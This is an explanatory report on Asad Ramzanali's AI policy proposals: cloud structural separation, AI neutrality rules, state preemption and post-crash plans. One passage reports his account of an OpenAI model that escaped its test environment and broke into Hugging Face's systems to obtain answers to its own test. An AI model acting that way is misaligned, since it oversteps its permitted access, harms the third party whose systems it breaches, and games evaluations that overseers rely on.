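# Asad Ramzanali on public AI options and the structure of the AI industry

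## Ramzanali's career, his general approach and his views on state AI laws

Asad Ramzanali is an American technology policy specialist who directs work on AI at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a center at Vanderbilt University that drafts proposals on economic regulation. He writes mostly about the companies that supply AI and their power over businesses that depend on them. His main proposals appear in three papers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025) proposes a law for cloud computing, the business of renting out processing, storage and software tools in large data centers. *AI Neutrality* (January 2026), which he wrote with Akhil Rajan, proposes a rule of equal treatment for companies that sell access to AI models. *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) is a plan for Congress to use if the boom in AI investment collapses. All three are based on the view that the United States already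 knows how to govern powerful industries, because it did so with railroads, banks and telephone networks. He also wants government to own some computing capacity and fund more research.

### Career

Ramzanali started in business before going into government. His official profile, Vanderbilt Law School's *Asad Ramzanali*, lists an economics degree from UCLA, a job on the corporate strategy team at Intuit (the maker of TurboTax), and then a program, backed by JPMorgan Chase, that invested in young financial technology companies serving low-income Americans. He helped set up that program, the Financial Solutions Lab, at a nonprofit, according to the Financial Health Network's *Asad Ramzanali*. In an interview with a progressive think tank, the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), he said he changed direction after seeing government fail to deal with problems that came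 out of the tech industry. He took a master's degree in public policy at Harvard.

He then spent four years working in Congress, first on a short fellowship with Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and then as legislative director for Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat whose California district included much of Silicon Valley. As legislative director, he ran Eshoo's work on bills. Ramzanali told the Roosevelt Institute that he had helped members write several well-regarded technology bills, but that none became law.

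From Congress he moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) under President Biden, whose term ended in January 2025. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate research across federal agencies, but it does not regulate companies. Ramzanali was its chief of staff and deputy director for strategy, with the rank of special assistant to the president. His titles suggest that he ran the office for its director, Arati Prabhakar, and planned its priorities, but his biographies don't describe his duties or credit him with any particular policy. The office's AI projects in those years, such as a June 2024 conference on using AI for drug development, teaching and weather prediction, should therefore be credited to the office rather than to him personally.

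Ramzanali moved to Vanderbilt in about early 2025. According to Vanderbilt Law School, the university announced the Policy Accelerator in February 2023. The school's notice of his appointment, *Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Expands Leadership Team*, places the appointment two years after the launch.

The center's argument for government-owned AI is older than that, and its main author is Ganesh Sitaraman, the law professor who directs the center. Sitaraman wrote with Tejas Narechania on antimonopoly rules for AI. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* credits *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024) to Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, and *The Global Rise of Public AI* (May 2025) to Sitaraman and Karun Parek. Ramzanali did not co-write any of these. For him, the Accelerator's *Publications* lists the cloud paper, a seven-part agenda for small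 technology companies (February 2026) and a paper with Benjamin Dinovelli on laying conduit for internet cables. He has also written a catalogue of 34 ways to tax AI.

Sitaraman and Ramzanali's joint work consists of short pieces, including the article "No Handouts for Data Centers" (August 2025) and an opinion piece in TIME, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator lists under both names. In an article for ProMarket, Ramzanali and Joel Thayer argued that Google's illegal search monopoly had paid for its lead in AI.

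### The AI stack and four policy tools

Ramzanali almost always starts with a diagram he calls the AI stack. Its four layers, from top to bottom, are applications, AI models, cloud computing and chips.

ChatGPT shows how the layers connect. A person who asks it to rewrite a letter is using an application. The application passes the request to one of OpenAI's GPT models, a very large piece of software. That model runs in data centers, many of which OpenAI rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft. The data centers hold specialized chips, mostly Nvidia designs that a Taiwanese company manufactures. OpenAI therefore owns the top two layers of its product and depends on other firms for much of the rest. Google, by contrast, owns the application, model and data centers behind Gemini, and it also designs chips for those data centers.

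In his written evidence to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025), Ramzanali put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds of the cloud market by revenue. He noted that each of them also designs chips, builds models and controls important applications. A model developer's cloud provider may therefore also be its investor, customer and competitor.

He concedes that the diagram leaves out a lot, including research, skilled workers and the content used to train models. It is useful because it stops people from talking about "AI policy" as if it were one problem. His best example is chips. Once policymakers separated chip design from manufacturing, they could see that manufacturing had concentrated in Taiwan, and Congress responded with the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes factories in the United States. A debate about AI in general would probably not have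 led to that law.

Four tools recur in his proposals:

- Structural separation forbids one company to own two lines of business whose interests conflict. A railroad that may not own coal mines is the standard case.
- A neutrality rule obliges a company to treat similarly situated customers alike in access, price and quality of service. The company can stay in both businesses, but it can't use one to favor itself in the other.
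- Utility-style regulation is the wider set of duties that governments have placed on railroads, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. It includes duties to serve all comers and to charge fair prices, along with limits on lines of business.
- A public option is a service that government provides at a reasonable price alongside private ones, as the Postal Service does with parcels.

### "Normal" tools and the railroad analogy

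Ramzanali's shortest statement of his method is a May 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, which he gave to AI safety and policy people at an event held by the research organization FAR.AI. The title borrows from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology, closer to electricity than to the superhuman minds of science fiction. Ramzanali agrees with them, but he told the audience that they didn't need to agree. His method is to split AI into its layers, find the problem that exists today in each layer, and apply a remedy that has worked before on a similar problem.

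He then applied the procedure to cloud computing. He found that large cloud companies were reserving scarce computing for firms they had invested in, ahead of other startups. He listed interoperability (making it possible to combine or switch services), nondiscrimination and structural separation as remedies. He thought policy debate had focused on deepfakes at the top of the stack and chip exports at the bottom, and had neglected the middle.

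Ramzanali's "normal" approach is ambitious. He told the Roosevelt Institute that the country has built up "regulatory debt", comparing it to the shortcuts that pile up in old software until engineers have to redesign the whole system. He thinks Congress should have passed a privacy law at least a decade ago and should now ban business models that rely on surveillance. He has little patience for laws that give people one more hidden setting to switch off.

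The procedure works well for visible problems with familiar causes. It is less useful for a danger with no close precedent, and his own position on this point has changed. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee in July, he described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment that month and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to its own test. He called for a legal requirement that government agencies test models before release for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The requirement would cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, but he did not want it to amount to a ban on them. He based his argument on the scale of the threat and cited no earlier industry where such testing had worked. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it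 differs from the method he used in the 2025 talk.

Ramzanali relies most on an analogy to railroads. He describes a nineteenth-century stack in which coal corresponds to chips, railroads to cloud computing, steel mills and other plants to models, and manufactured goods to applications. Railroads charged farmers more for short trips than large shippers paid for long ones. From 1867, farmers and small businesses organized in the Grange movement and won state laws against the practice. Courts struck down state laws, and in 1887 Congress banned price discrimination nationally and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the ban. Later laws dealt with railroads that owned coal (1906), steamboat (1912) and trucking (1940) businesses.

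In the talk, Ramzanali oversimplified this history. He said that railroad companies had 90 percent of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century, and that this was why states, and then Congress, passed laws on fair pricing. But the pricing laws came first, by decades in the case of the states. The figure was also too broad. In his House testimony four days later, he correctly said that six railroads had captured 90 percent of the market in *anthracite*, a hard coal that came almost entirely from eastern Pennsylvania and made up only about a fifth of American coal output in 1900.

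The testimony describes the Hepburn Act of 1906 as requiring railroads to divest their coal holdings, but the act instead forbade a railroad to haul most goods that it had itself mined or made. In 1909 the Supreme Court read that clause narrowly, so a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. Separating the two businesses took years of further lawsuits. The episode still supports Ramzanali's claim that Congress has separated industries before. It also suggests that the success of a separation law for AI would depend on how it defines ownership, since the large cloud companies both build models and hold stakes in other model developers.

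The two industries also differ in important ways. Many farmers had only one railroad within reach, while a startup can choose among several cloud companies, even if switching is costly. The railroads owned the anthracite, whereas Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, is independent of the cloud companies that buy from it. By July 2026 Ramzanali was describing his telecommunications examples as "far from perfect analogs" that at least supply precedents. That seems about right for the railroad examples as well. They show that Congress can impose such rules, but they offer little evidence of how the rules would affect prices or investment in AI.

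### State AI laws

Ramzanali also used railroad history in his argument about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. On 4 June he appeared before the House subcommittee on communications and technology, where he had once worked for a member. The hearing was meant to cover AI in telecommunications, but Broadband Breakfast's *House Panel Divided on 10-Year AI Moratorium* (2025) describes it quickly turning into a fight over the moratorium.

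His written testimony asked Congress to encourage enforcement of existing laws, leave states free to experiment, and pass new federal laws where gaps remain. He argued that existing law already covers a good deal of AI. The Federal Communications Commission had applied a 1991 law on telephone marketing to robocalls with AI-generated voices, and Texas had sued a healthcare company over deceptive claims about the accuracy of its AI. States had acted first on what existing law did not cover. The state bills that had become law were fairly limited, with aims such as requiring basic transparency, preventing scams and protecting renters from algorithmic price-setting, though critics complained that hundreds of bills had been proposed.

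At the hearing, according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), he contrasted the moratorium with railroad regulation, where Congress had replaced state protections with comparable national ones. The moratorium, he argued, would remove state protections without replacing them. Asked for a concrete harm, he pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring and described résumé-screening software that had rejected women for computer science jobs. He added that the company had dealt with the fault itself. The example is therefore better evidence that the harm is real than that the law prevents it.

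Another witness, Chip Pickering, argued for a single national rule. He is a former Republican congressman from Mississippi who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include fiber network companies. He counted about 1,000 AI bills across the states and said the delay and unpredictability of a patchwork of state laws would harm the country. He argued that heavy regulation hurts new entrants most, because large companies can pay for the staff to manage it. He noted that Colorado's own governor had raised concerns about that state's AI law. As precedents, he pointed out that Congress had barred states from taxing internet access, first for three years and later permanently, and that in 1993 it had stopped them from regulating wireless companies' rates.

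Pickering's point about new entrants bears directly on Ramzanali's own concerns, since the purpose of much of his work is to protect startups. Ramzanali came closest to answering it when he said that laws against irresponsible practices don't threaten responsible innovation. That may be true of any one law, but it doesn't address the cost to a ten-person company of following many different ones.

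Others share Pickering's view for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that states were importing heavy European-style rules, and urged Congress to set a national framework promptly. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, told the June hearing that he wanted one federal standard made from the best state laws, but he thought a ten-year freeze would signal to Congress that it had ten years to write one.

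The history of railroad regulation gives some support to Peters as well as to Ramzanali. Congress acted in 1887 partly because the Supreme Court had ruled the year before that a state could not regulate rates on journeys across state lines, and AI services routinely cross state lines. Both object to removing state law before a federal law replaces it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified the same gap in federal law as a source of confusion in the debate, and concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, though Congress could sensibly start with national security.

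The moratorium's sponsors cut it from ten years to five, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to federal broadband money, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip it from the bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection but sees lasting pressure to centralize. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to a Center for American Progress report on preemption. Congress passed the defense bill without it, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

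Ramzanali has said little about preemption outside Congress. The Roosevelt interview does not discuss it, and the two pieces on TIME's *Asad Ramzanali* page are about breaking up AI companies and the investment bubble. His fullest later statement is his Senate testimony of July 2026, which concerns data centers more than models. He modeled his proposal on cable television. Under a 1984 law, local governments grant cable franchises and may charge up to 5 percent of revenue, while the federal regulator sets technical standards. For data centers, he proposed federal limits on emissions and a local right to refuse construction. More than 100 municipalities had by then used that right to pass moratoriums. He called the moratoriums a blunt tool but wanted to keep them legal.

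Ramzanali asked Congress to set rules for AI models on testing and equal treatment of customers, but he did not say whether states could go further than the federal rules.

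## A law to separate and regulate cloud companies

Ramzanali's most detailed proposal concerns cloud computing. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) contains forty pages of argument and a sample bill that would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google divest their cloud businesses within a year. He told James Baratta of *The American Prospect* that the bill was a "starting point" for lawmakers, who rarely have time to work out the definitions themselves.

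The industry divides cloud computing into three kinds of service. Infrastructure services (IaaS) are rented processors, storage and networks. Platform services (PaaS) are tools developers use to build and run their own software. Software services (SaaS) are finished products, such as web-based email. The bill regulates companies that sell infrastructure or platform services, which Ramzanali regards as a bottleneck for other technologies.

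### Five market failures

Ramzanali identifies five features of the market that weaken competition, starting with its concentration. New cloud companies need scarce chips, a great deal of power and very large data centers, and few grow large enough to bring down their costs per customer. Citing Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Ramzanali says the three leaders, known as hyperscalers, earn profit margins well above what a competitive market would allow.

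The hyperscalers operate in every layer of the AI stack, and this vertical integration gives them a reason to favor their own products and the startups they have invested in. Ramzanali's best example comes from a January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By his account, the FTC found that one hyperscaler had denied scarce chips to a startup to serve a large AI partner. This is a single case, and he doesn't name the companies, but it shows a customer actually losing out.

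Each hyperscaler belongs to a conglomerate that can use its strength in other markets to win cloud contracts. Amazon reportedly would not let WarnerMedia launch its HBO Max streaming service on Amazon's Fire TV devices unless WarnerMedia extended its cloud contract.

Customers also struggle to compare prices. The hyperscalers negotiate private discounts with companies that commit to spending a set amount, and give startups free computing through cloud credits. France's competition authority observed that the credits reach customers just as they are making long-term technical choices. A startup that builds its product on free Amazon computing will probably stay with Amazon when the credits run out.

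Finally, switching providers is expensive. A customer that leaves has to retrain staff and rewrite software for the new provider's tools, and the old provider may charge "egress fees" for the data it takes out. Bringing data in is free, which suggests that egress fees reflect more than the cost of moving data. Some hyperscalers have announced plans to phase out these fees, but Ramzanali expects other obstacles to limit the effect, such as higher Microsoft Office license costs for customers who move data out of Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

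### How concentrated the market is

Ramzanali puts the hyperscalers' combined share of the worldwide cloud market at 66 percent. He compares this with the top three companies' shares of American broadband (68 percent), airlines (63 percent) and banking (35 percent). The comparison is rough, because the other figures are national. It also doesn't show that a market this concentrated needs economic regulation. Airlines are about as concentrated, and Congress voted in 1978 to stop controlling their fares.

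The 66 percent figure was out of date when Ramzanali published it. His chart is labeled as the fourth quarter of 2024, but it cites *Cloud Market Gets its Mojo Back* (2024), a February 2024 release from the market research firm Synergy Research Group that covers the fourth quarter of 2023. Synergy's release a year later, *Cloud Market Jumped to $330 billion in 2024* (2025), covers the quarter on his label. He used newer figures in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The latest figures are in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

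| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 31% | 24% | 11% | 67% |
| Q4 2024 | 30% | 21% | 12% | 63% |
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

(Synergy rounds its figures, so some rows don't add up exactly.)

At least part of the drop during 2024 came from a change of method. In *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), Synergy disclosed that it had reclassified some of Microsoft's revenue as finished software, which lowered Microsoft's share of this market. Synergy's later figures, in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), show the top three's combined share rising from 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 63 percent two years later. It has since fallen back to about 61 percent, so it has barely changed in three years, while quarterly spending in the market has more than doubled to $168 billion.

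Critics have also used market shares to argue that the cloud market is competitive. *Dark Clouds Ahead*, a paper by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, relies on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and since 2023 US antitrust agencies have considered a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The Forum calculated 1,671 for the cloud market. The shares for the third quarter of 2026 give about 1,350.

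The result depends on how the market is defined, though. Gartner (2025) measured infrastructure services alone and gave Amazon 37.7 percent, Microsoft 23.9 percent and Google 9.0 percent for 2024, which puts the index above 2,100. Synergy's broader definition is closer to what the bill would regulate, and under it the market is only moderately concentrated.

Ramzanali's case depends heavily on the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. In August 2025 he found that the largest cloud companies offered the three leading developers' models as built-in services only where they had a financial stake in the developer. Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5, Amazon and Google offered Anthropic's Claude, and only Google offered Gemini, its own model.

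Those ties soon changed when Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025 and began offering Claude on Azure. By March 2026, Amazon held a stake in OpenAI. A startup that wants Claude can now choose among three clouds, so exclusive access is less of a worry. But the conflict of interest has spread, because each hyperscaler now has a financial interest in more of the companies that compete with its other customers.

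### Structural separation

The bill's main remedy is structural separation. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, no company could both sell infrastructure or platform services and own a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software. The ban extends to parent companies, so Amazon would have to part with Amazon Web Services (AWS). A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations. Nobody could work for both kinds of company or sit on the boards of both, since shared staff could pass on confidential information.

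Earlier proposals, such as the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have let the FTC decide case by case which companies to split. Ramzanali wants the split to happen automatically. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would publish a list of common cloud services within six months, but companies would have to separate whether or not it did.

His precedents include banking as well as railroads. Congress confined national banks to "the business of banking" in 1863, separated them from much of the securities business in 1933, and restricted their parent companies' ownership of other businesses in 1956. Ramzanali takes his justifications from Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden. The two that matter most here are that separation removes the conflict of interest itself and that it is easier to enforce than a rule that requires a regulator to spot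 each act of favoritism.

The proposal also addresses the kind of share-ownership loophole that weakened the railroad law of 1906. A 25 percent stake would count as control. Smaller stakes would be illegal if they gave the holder sensitive information or influence over strategy, so Google's stake in Anthropic, which Ramzanali puts at 14 percent, would be legal only if it gave Google neither.

The bill would separate AWS from Amazon's online store, Alexa and Amazon's own AI models. Amazon couldn't keep the store and AWS together by giving up its models, because the store also uses AI. AWS would also lose part of its current business, because the bill, as drafted, forbids a cloud company from running a business that makes AI models available to others. AWS does this through its Bedrock service, which offers customers ready-to-use models from several developers. Those customers would have to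 rent machines from AWS and install a model themselves, or buy access elsewhere.

Google would have to part with Google Cloud, but it could keep the data centers behind Search and Gemini, because the bill exempts computing that a company runs only for itself. It would still own the chips, data centers, models and applications for its own AI products. Meta, which builds both data centers and models, would not have to change anything as long as it rented no computing to outsiders. Ramzanali acknowledges this gap but accepts it because companies of all sizes still run their own servers, and he thinks a law covering them all would be hard to administer.

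The bill sets no minimum company size, which causes the opposite problem. Ramzanali thinks a threshold is unnecessary because small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market, but a small web host that rents out servers and also sells email accounts would break the law. Synergy now ranks Anthropic and OpenAI among the top 20 cloud providers, and if their services met the bill's definitions, they would have to give up either those services or their models. The law could then stop AI developers from building clouds to compete with the hyperscalers, even though it is meant to protect them from those companies.

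### "Glass-Steagall for AI"

In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Ramzanali proposed a broader separation. He named it after the Glass-Steagall Act, the sections of a 1933 banking law that separated commercial banks from investment banks and forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split in two. This proposal addresses financial risk rather than unfair treatment of customers, the cloud bill's main concern. He argues that cloud and chip companies with stakes in AI developers have an incentive to subsidize them, which encourages more construction than demand justifies.

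The proposal would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centers, chip businesses or the energy and network systems that serve them. These companies could still buy computing under ordinary commercial contracts. Alphabet, Google's parent, would have to give up its data centers and chip division along with Google Cloud. OpenAI would have to leave Stargate, its data center venture with Oracle, and Nvidia would have to sell its investments in AI developers.

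As written, the proposal would cover Meta, which develops models and owns data centers. But Ramzanali leaves Meta off his list of companies that would have to split, although he describes it as vertically integrated a page earlier. He calls the list illustrative, so the omission may mean little.

The broader wording recreates the problem the private-cloud exemption was meant to avoid. A bank that writes its own fraud-detection software with AI could not own a data center. Ramzanali has not published a sample bill for this proposal, so it is unclear how he would exclude such cases.

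Allowing commercial contracts also limits how much the separation could protect against a crash. OpenAI could sell its interest in Stargate and remain Stargate's only customer. If OpenAI then failed to pay, the remaining owners would be left with the data centers and the debt. Ramzanali hopes that AI companies would face tougher questions if they had to raise money from investors other than their suppliers. That seems plausible, but AI and cloud companies would still depend on each other financially.

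The banking precedent is disputed for a similar reason. Congress repealed the core of Glass-Steagall in 1999, and Ramzanali notes that some people blame the law's decline for the 2008 financial crisis. But Lehman Brothers, whose collapse set off the worst of the crisis, was already an investment bank separate from the big commercial banks.

### Objections to a breakup

The American Action Forum was responding to earlier breakup proposals, but several of its arguments apply to Ramzanali's. It warned that customers would have to buy servers, platforms and software from different companies and connect them, which would cost more and be less secure. Ramzanali's proposal avoids some of this because it would keep infrastructure and platform services together, which he thinks isn't feasible to separate today. Customers would still lose the convenience of services such as Bedrock.

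*The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, an essay on the software developers' website High Scalability, replies to the writer Cory Doctorow, who had also called for separation. It argues that there is no natural dividing line, because everything a cloud company sells is a service built on other services. This is a serious problem for Ramzanali's bill, which relies on general NIST definitions to distinguish a platform from finished software. AWS advertises 356 products, and courts would have to settle the doubtful cases.

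The essay's main example is less convincing. It argues that Amazon would not have developed Nitro, a combination of hardware and software that makes its servers faster and more secure, if it had been only a platform provider. But Nitro is part of the infrastructure, so AWS would keep it and still benefit from improving it. Google's AI chips are a harder case for Ramzanali because Google develops them alongside its own models, and his 2026 proposal would put the two in separate companies.

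High Scalability also predicts that separated cloud companies would invest less, because they would pay for the data centers while other companies shared the income from the services that run on them. Ramzanali worries more about the applications that never get built if hyperscalers can choose which companies succeed. Neither offers much evidence. Cloud spending grew 55 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the present structure is not preventing growth, but we can't tell from that figure which products failed because a hyperscaler favored its own.

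Ramzanali argues that a breakup wouldn't punish investors, because the owners in a divestment exchange one asset for another and may even gain. Stock markets often value a conglomerate at less than its parts would be worth separately. An independent AWS might also attract retailers that don't want to pay a competitor.

The sources he cites for this are largely business commentators and former executives who recommended voluntary breakups. A forced breakup is riskier because all three companies would have to separate within the same twelve months. AWS alone has annual sales of about $184 billion. AT&T had two years to break up its telephone system after agreeing to do so in 1982. Even if shareholders gained, that wouldn't show that cloud customers would benefit.

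The Forum would rather rely on existing antitrust law. It and Ramzanali agree that it is an abuse for Microsoft to charge some customers up to five times as much to run its software on a rival's cloud. Ramzanali accepts that lawsuits could achieve some of his aims. His main example, the government's case against IBM, supports both sides. The Justice Department dropped the case after 13 years, but pressure from it and from private suits had led IBM to start selling software separately from its computers in 1969. Ramzanali credits that decision with creating the modern software industry.

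### Measures that don't require a breakup

Ramzanali's other five measures could become law without structural separation, and some would fit the Forum's preference for targeted rules. One is a neutrality rule for the cloud, which would ban volume discounts, cloud credits, egress fees and discrimination between similar customers. Banning credits would deprive many startups and university researchers of free computing they use.

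Another measure would require data portability and interoperability. Portability means a customer can take all its data to another provider. Cloud companies would have to transfer the data without undue delay or charge, and in an open format where one exists. Interoperability means a customer can routinely use several clouds together. In Ramzanali's example, a life sciences company keeps its main systems at Amazon, analyzes business data on Azure and trains genetics models at CoreWeave, where chips are cheaper. Each year NIST would list the types of service that must work together, choosing those that customers use most and that can feasibly be made interoperable from a technical standpoint.

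The precedent is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let people keep their phone numbers when they changed companies and required networks to connect. Switching cloud services is more complicated, because large datasets would still take time to move and staff would still have to learn new tools. Cloud companies would also have to pay for the transfers and would probably recover the money through other prices. Even so, these rules directly address a problem that regulators in several countries have documented, and they don't depend on a disputed distinction between platforms and software.

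The remaining three measures concern national security. The first would make cloud computing the 17th sector that the federal government designates as critical infrastructure. In October 2025, human errors caused outages at Amazon and Microsoft that disrupted WhatsApp, Signal and the websites of Capital One and Alaska Airlines. Ramzanali compared the cloud to a dam, whose safety matters to every town downstream. Designation would help the government share intelligence about threats, track data centers and direct cloud capacity to defense in an emergency. It would not set reliability standards, so it would do little to prevent errors like those of October 2025.

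The second would bar foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia, and their citizens from controlling a cloud company, with control again starting at 25 percent. Every director would have to be an American citizen. As drafted, the citizenship rule seems to cover foreign companies that serve American customers, so a European cloud company with European directors would have to replace its board or leave the American market. That would reduce the competition that the rest of the bill is meant to increase.

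The third would require infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, and the bill would make it final within 90 days. Ramzanali would first remove a section on reporting the training of large AI models. Civil society groups had criticized that section as hard to administer and unsupported by proven risks. His call in July 2026 for mandatory testing of models before release suggests he has since become more worried about those risks.

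## A neutrality rule for AI model companies

Ramzanali's cloud bill would make cloud companies treat similar customers alike. *AI Neutrality* (2026), which Ramzanali wrote with Rajan, a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposes the same duty for the layer above cloud computing, where companies sell access to foundation models. These are large, general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A startup's software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and the startup pays for what it uses.

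### The Windsurf case

The paper's main evidence is a dispute over Windsurf, a coding agent (a program that writes and edits software on request). Windsurf's default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy the company for about $3 billion.

On 5 May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal. On about 3 June, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days later Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

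OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion for a license to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default model was again based on Claude.

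The case shows that a model company could cut off a successful customer in less than a week for a competitive reason, and some frustrated users left Windsurf. It can't show how often this happens. Anthropic's motives are also unclear. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had its own coding agent, Claude Code, and so had a second reason to weaken Windsurf, but Kaplan mentioned only OpenAI.

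Two similar disputes followed. In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted the AI company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, the largest independent coding agent. SpaceX later merged with xAI and bought Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

All three disputes involved a customer with ties to a competing model company. None was a case of a model company cutting off an independent startup simply for offering a competing product, which is what many founders fear.

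### Model companies as gatekeepers

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that startups depend on companies that have reasons to treat them badly. About half of the startups in two recent groups at Y Combinator, a startup investment program, were building AI applications, and most of those relied on someone else's model. Anthropic sells Claude to coding startups while competing with them through Claude Code. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI has an incentive to give Harvey better service than other legal startups. The paper offers no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

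To show that startups have few alternatives, the paper uses estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. The paper also puts total API spending at $37 billion, which is too high because Menlo's figure covered all business spending on generative AI, including finished applications.

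Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the firm's November survey of the market, gives Anthropic 55 percent of API spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. If those shares are right, the model market scores above 4,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, against about 1,350 for cloud computing.

Other measures produce different rankings. Vercel runs a service that lets developers switch between models, and TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic took 65.1 percent of spending there in July 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, shows a closer race using data from the payments company Ramp. In October, 44.8 percent of American businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, though this counts customers rather than money. An earlier survey from another venture firm, a16z's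 *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gave OpenAI about 56 percent of spending. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported which platforms companies mainly use to build AI agents, and OpenAI led with 33 percent, followed by Google with 24 percent and Anthropic with 11 percent. A few companies dominate on most of these measures.

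The best evidence for the conflict of interest comes from coding tools. According to Menlo Ventures, annual spending on the model companies' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all other coding tools grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. The other companies' share of the market fell from about three quarters to under a third. The model companies may simply have built better products, but they now have much more revenue to protect from customers who compete with them.

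### What the rule would require

The paper's sample bill prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers". The ban covers prices, discounts and free trials, as well as speed, usage limits, reliability and access to particular versions of a model. It applies even when the favored customer is one that the model company owns, has invested in or works with as a partner. The bill also forbids a model company to:

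- sell a model only in a bundle with products the customer doesn't need in order to use it
- favor its affiliates when computing is scarce
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once
- use private business information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Model companies would have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service.

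The bill doesn't define either of its two key phrases. Its wording comes from the Communications Act of 1934, under which regulators asked whether two telephone customers were buying similar services, whether the company had treated them differently, and whether it could justify the difference. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, the short version of the paper, is the clearest guide to "similarly situated". A company could sell several levels of service at different prices, but it would have to treat everyone who bought the same level alike.

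The bill covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, whatever their size. It defines a foundation model so broadly that an email spam filter might count. The narrower definition used elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, would work better.

A more serious gap is that the bill may not stop a company from favoring its own products. The paper says the rule should cover this, but the bill protects "customers", and Claude Code isn't obviously a customer of Anthropic. Lawmakers would need to fix this, because favoring its own products is a model company's main reason to discriminate.

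A model company could still lawfully turn away businesses that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on federal sanctions, export-control or national security lists. It could also comply with court orders and other laws. Another exception is clearly meant to let it act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats, but it is badly drafted. Its literal meaning is only that the law doesn't *require* companies to guard against these things.

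The bill does not specify how it would be enforced. Congress could assign enforcement to the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, and could let state attorneys general and injured companies sue.

### From railroads to net neutrality

The duty to treat customers alike is much older than AI. English courts have applied a version of it to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. Congress imposed it on railroads in 1887 and telephone companies in 1934. In 1971 the FCC made rules for telephone companies' dealings with computer services. The legal scholar Tim Wu calls these the "first net neutrality rules". In 2003 Wu proposed net neutrality for broadband to stop internet providers from favoring some online services over others.

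The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the FCC lacked the authority. California's own 2018 law survived a court challenge.

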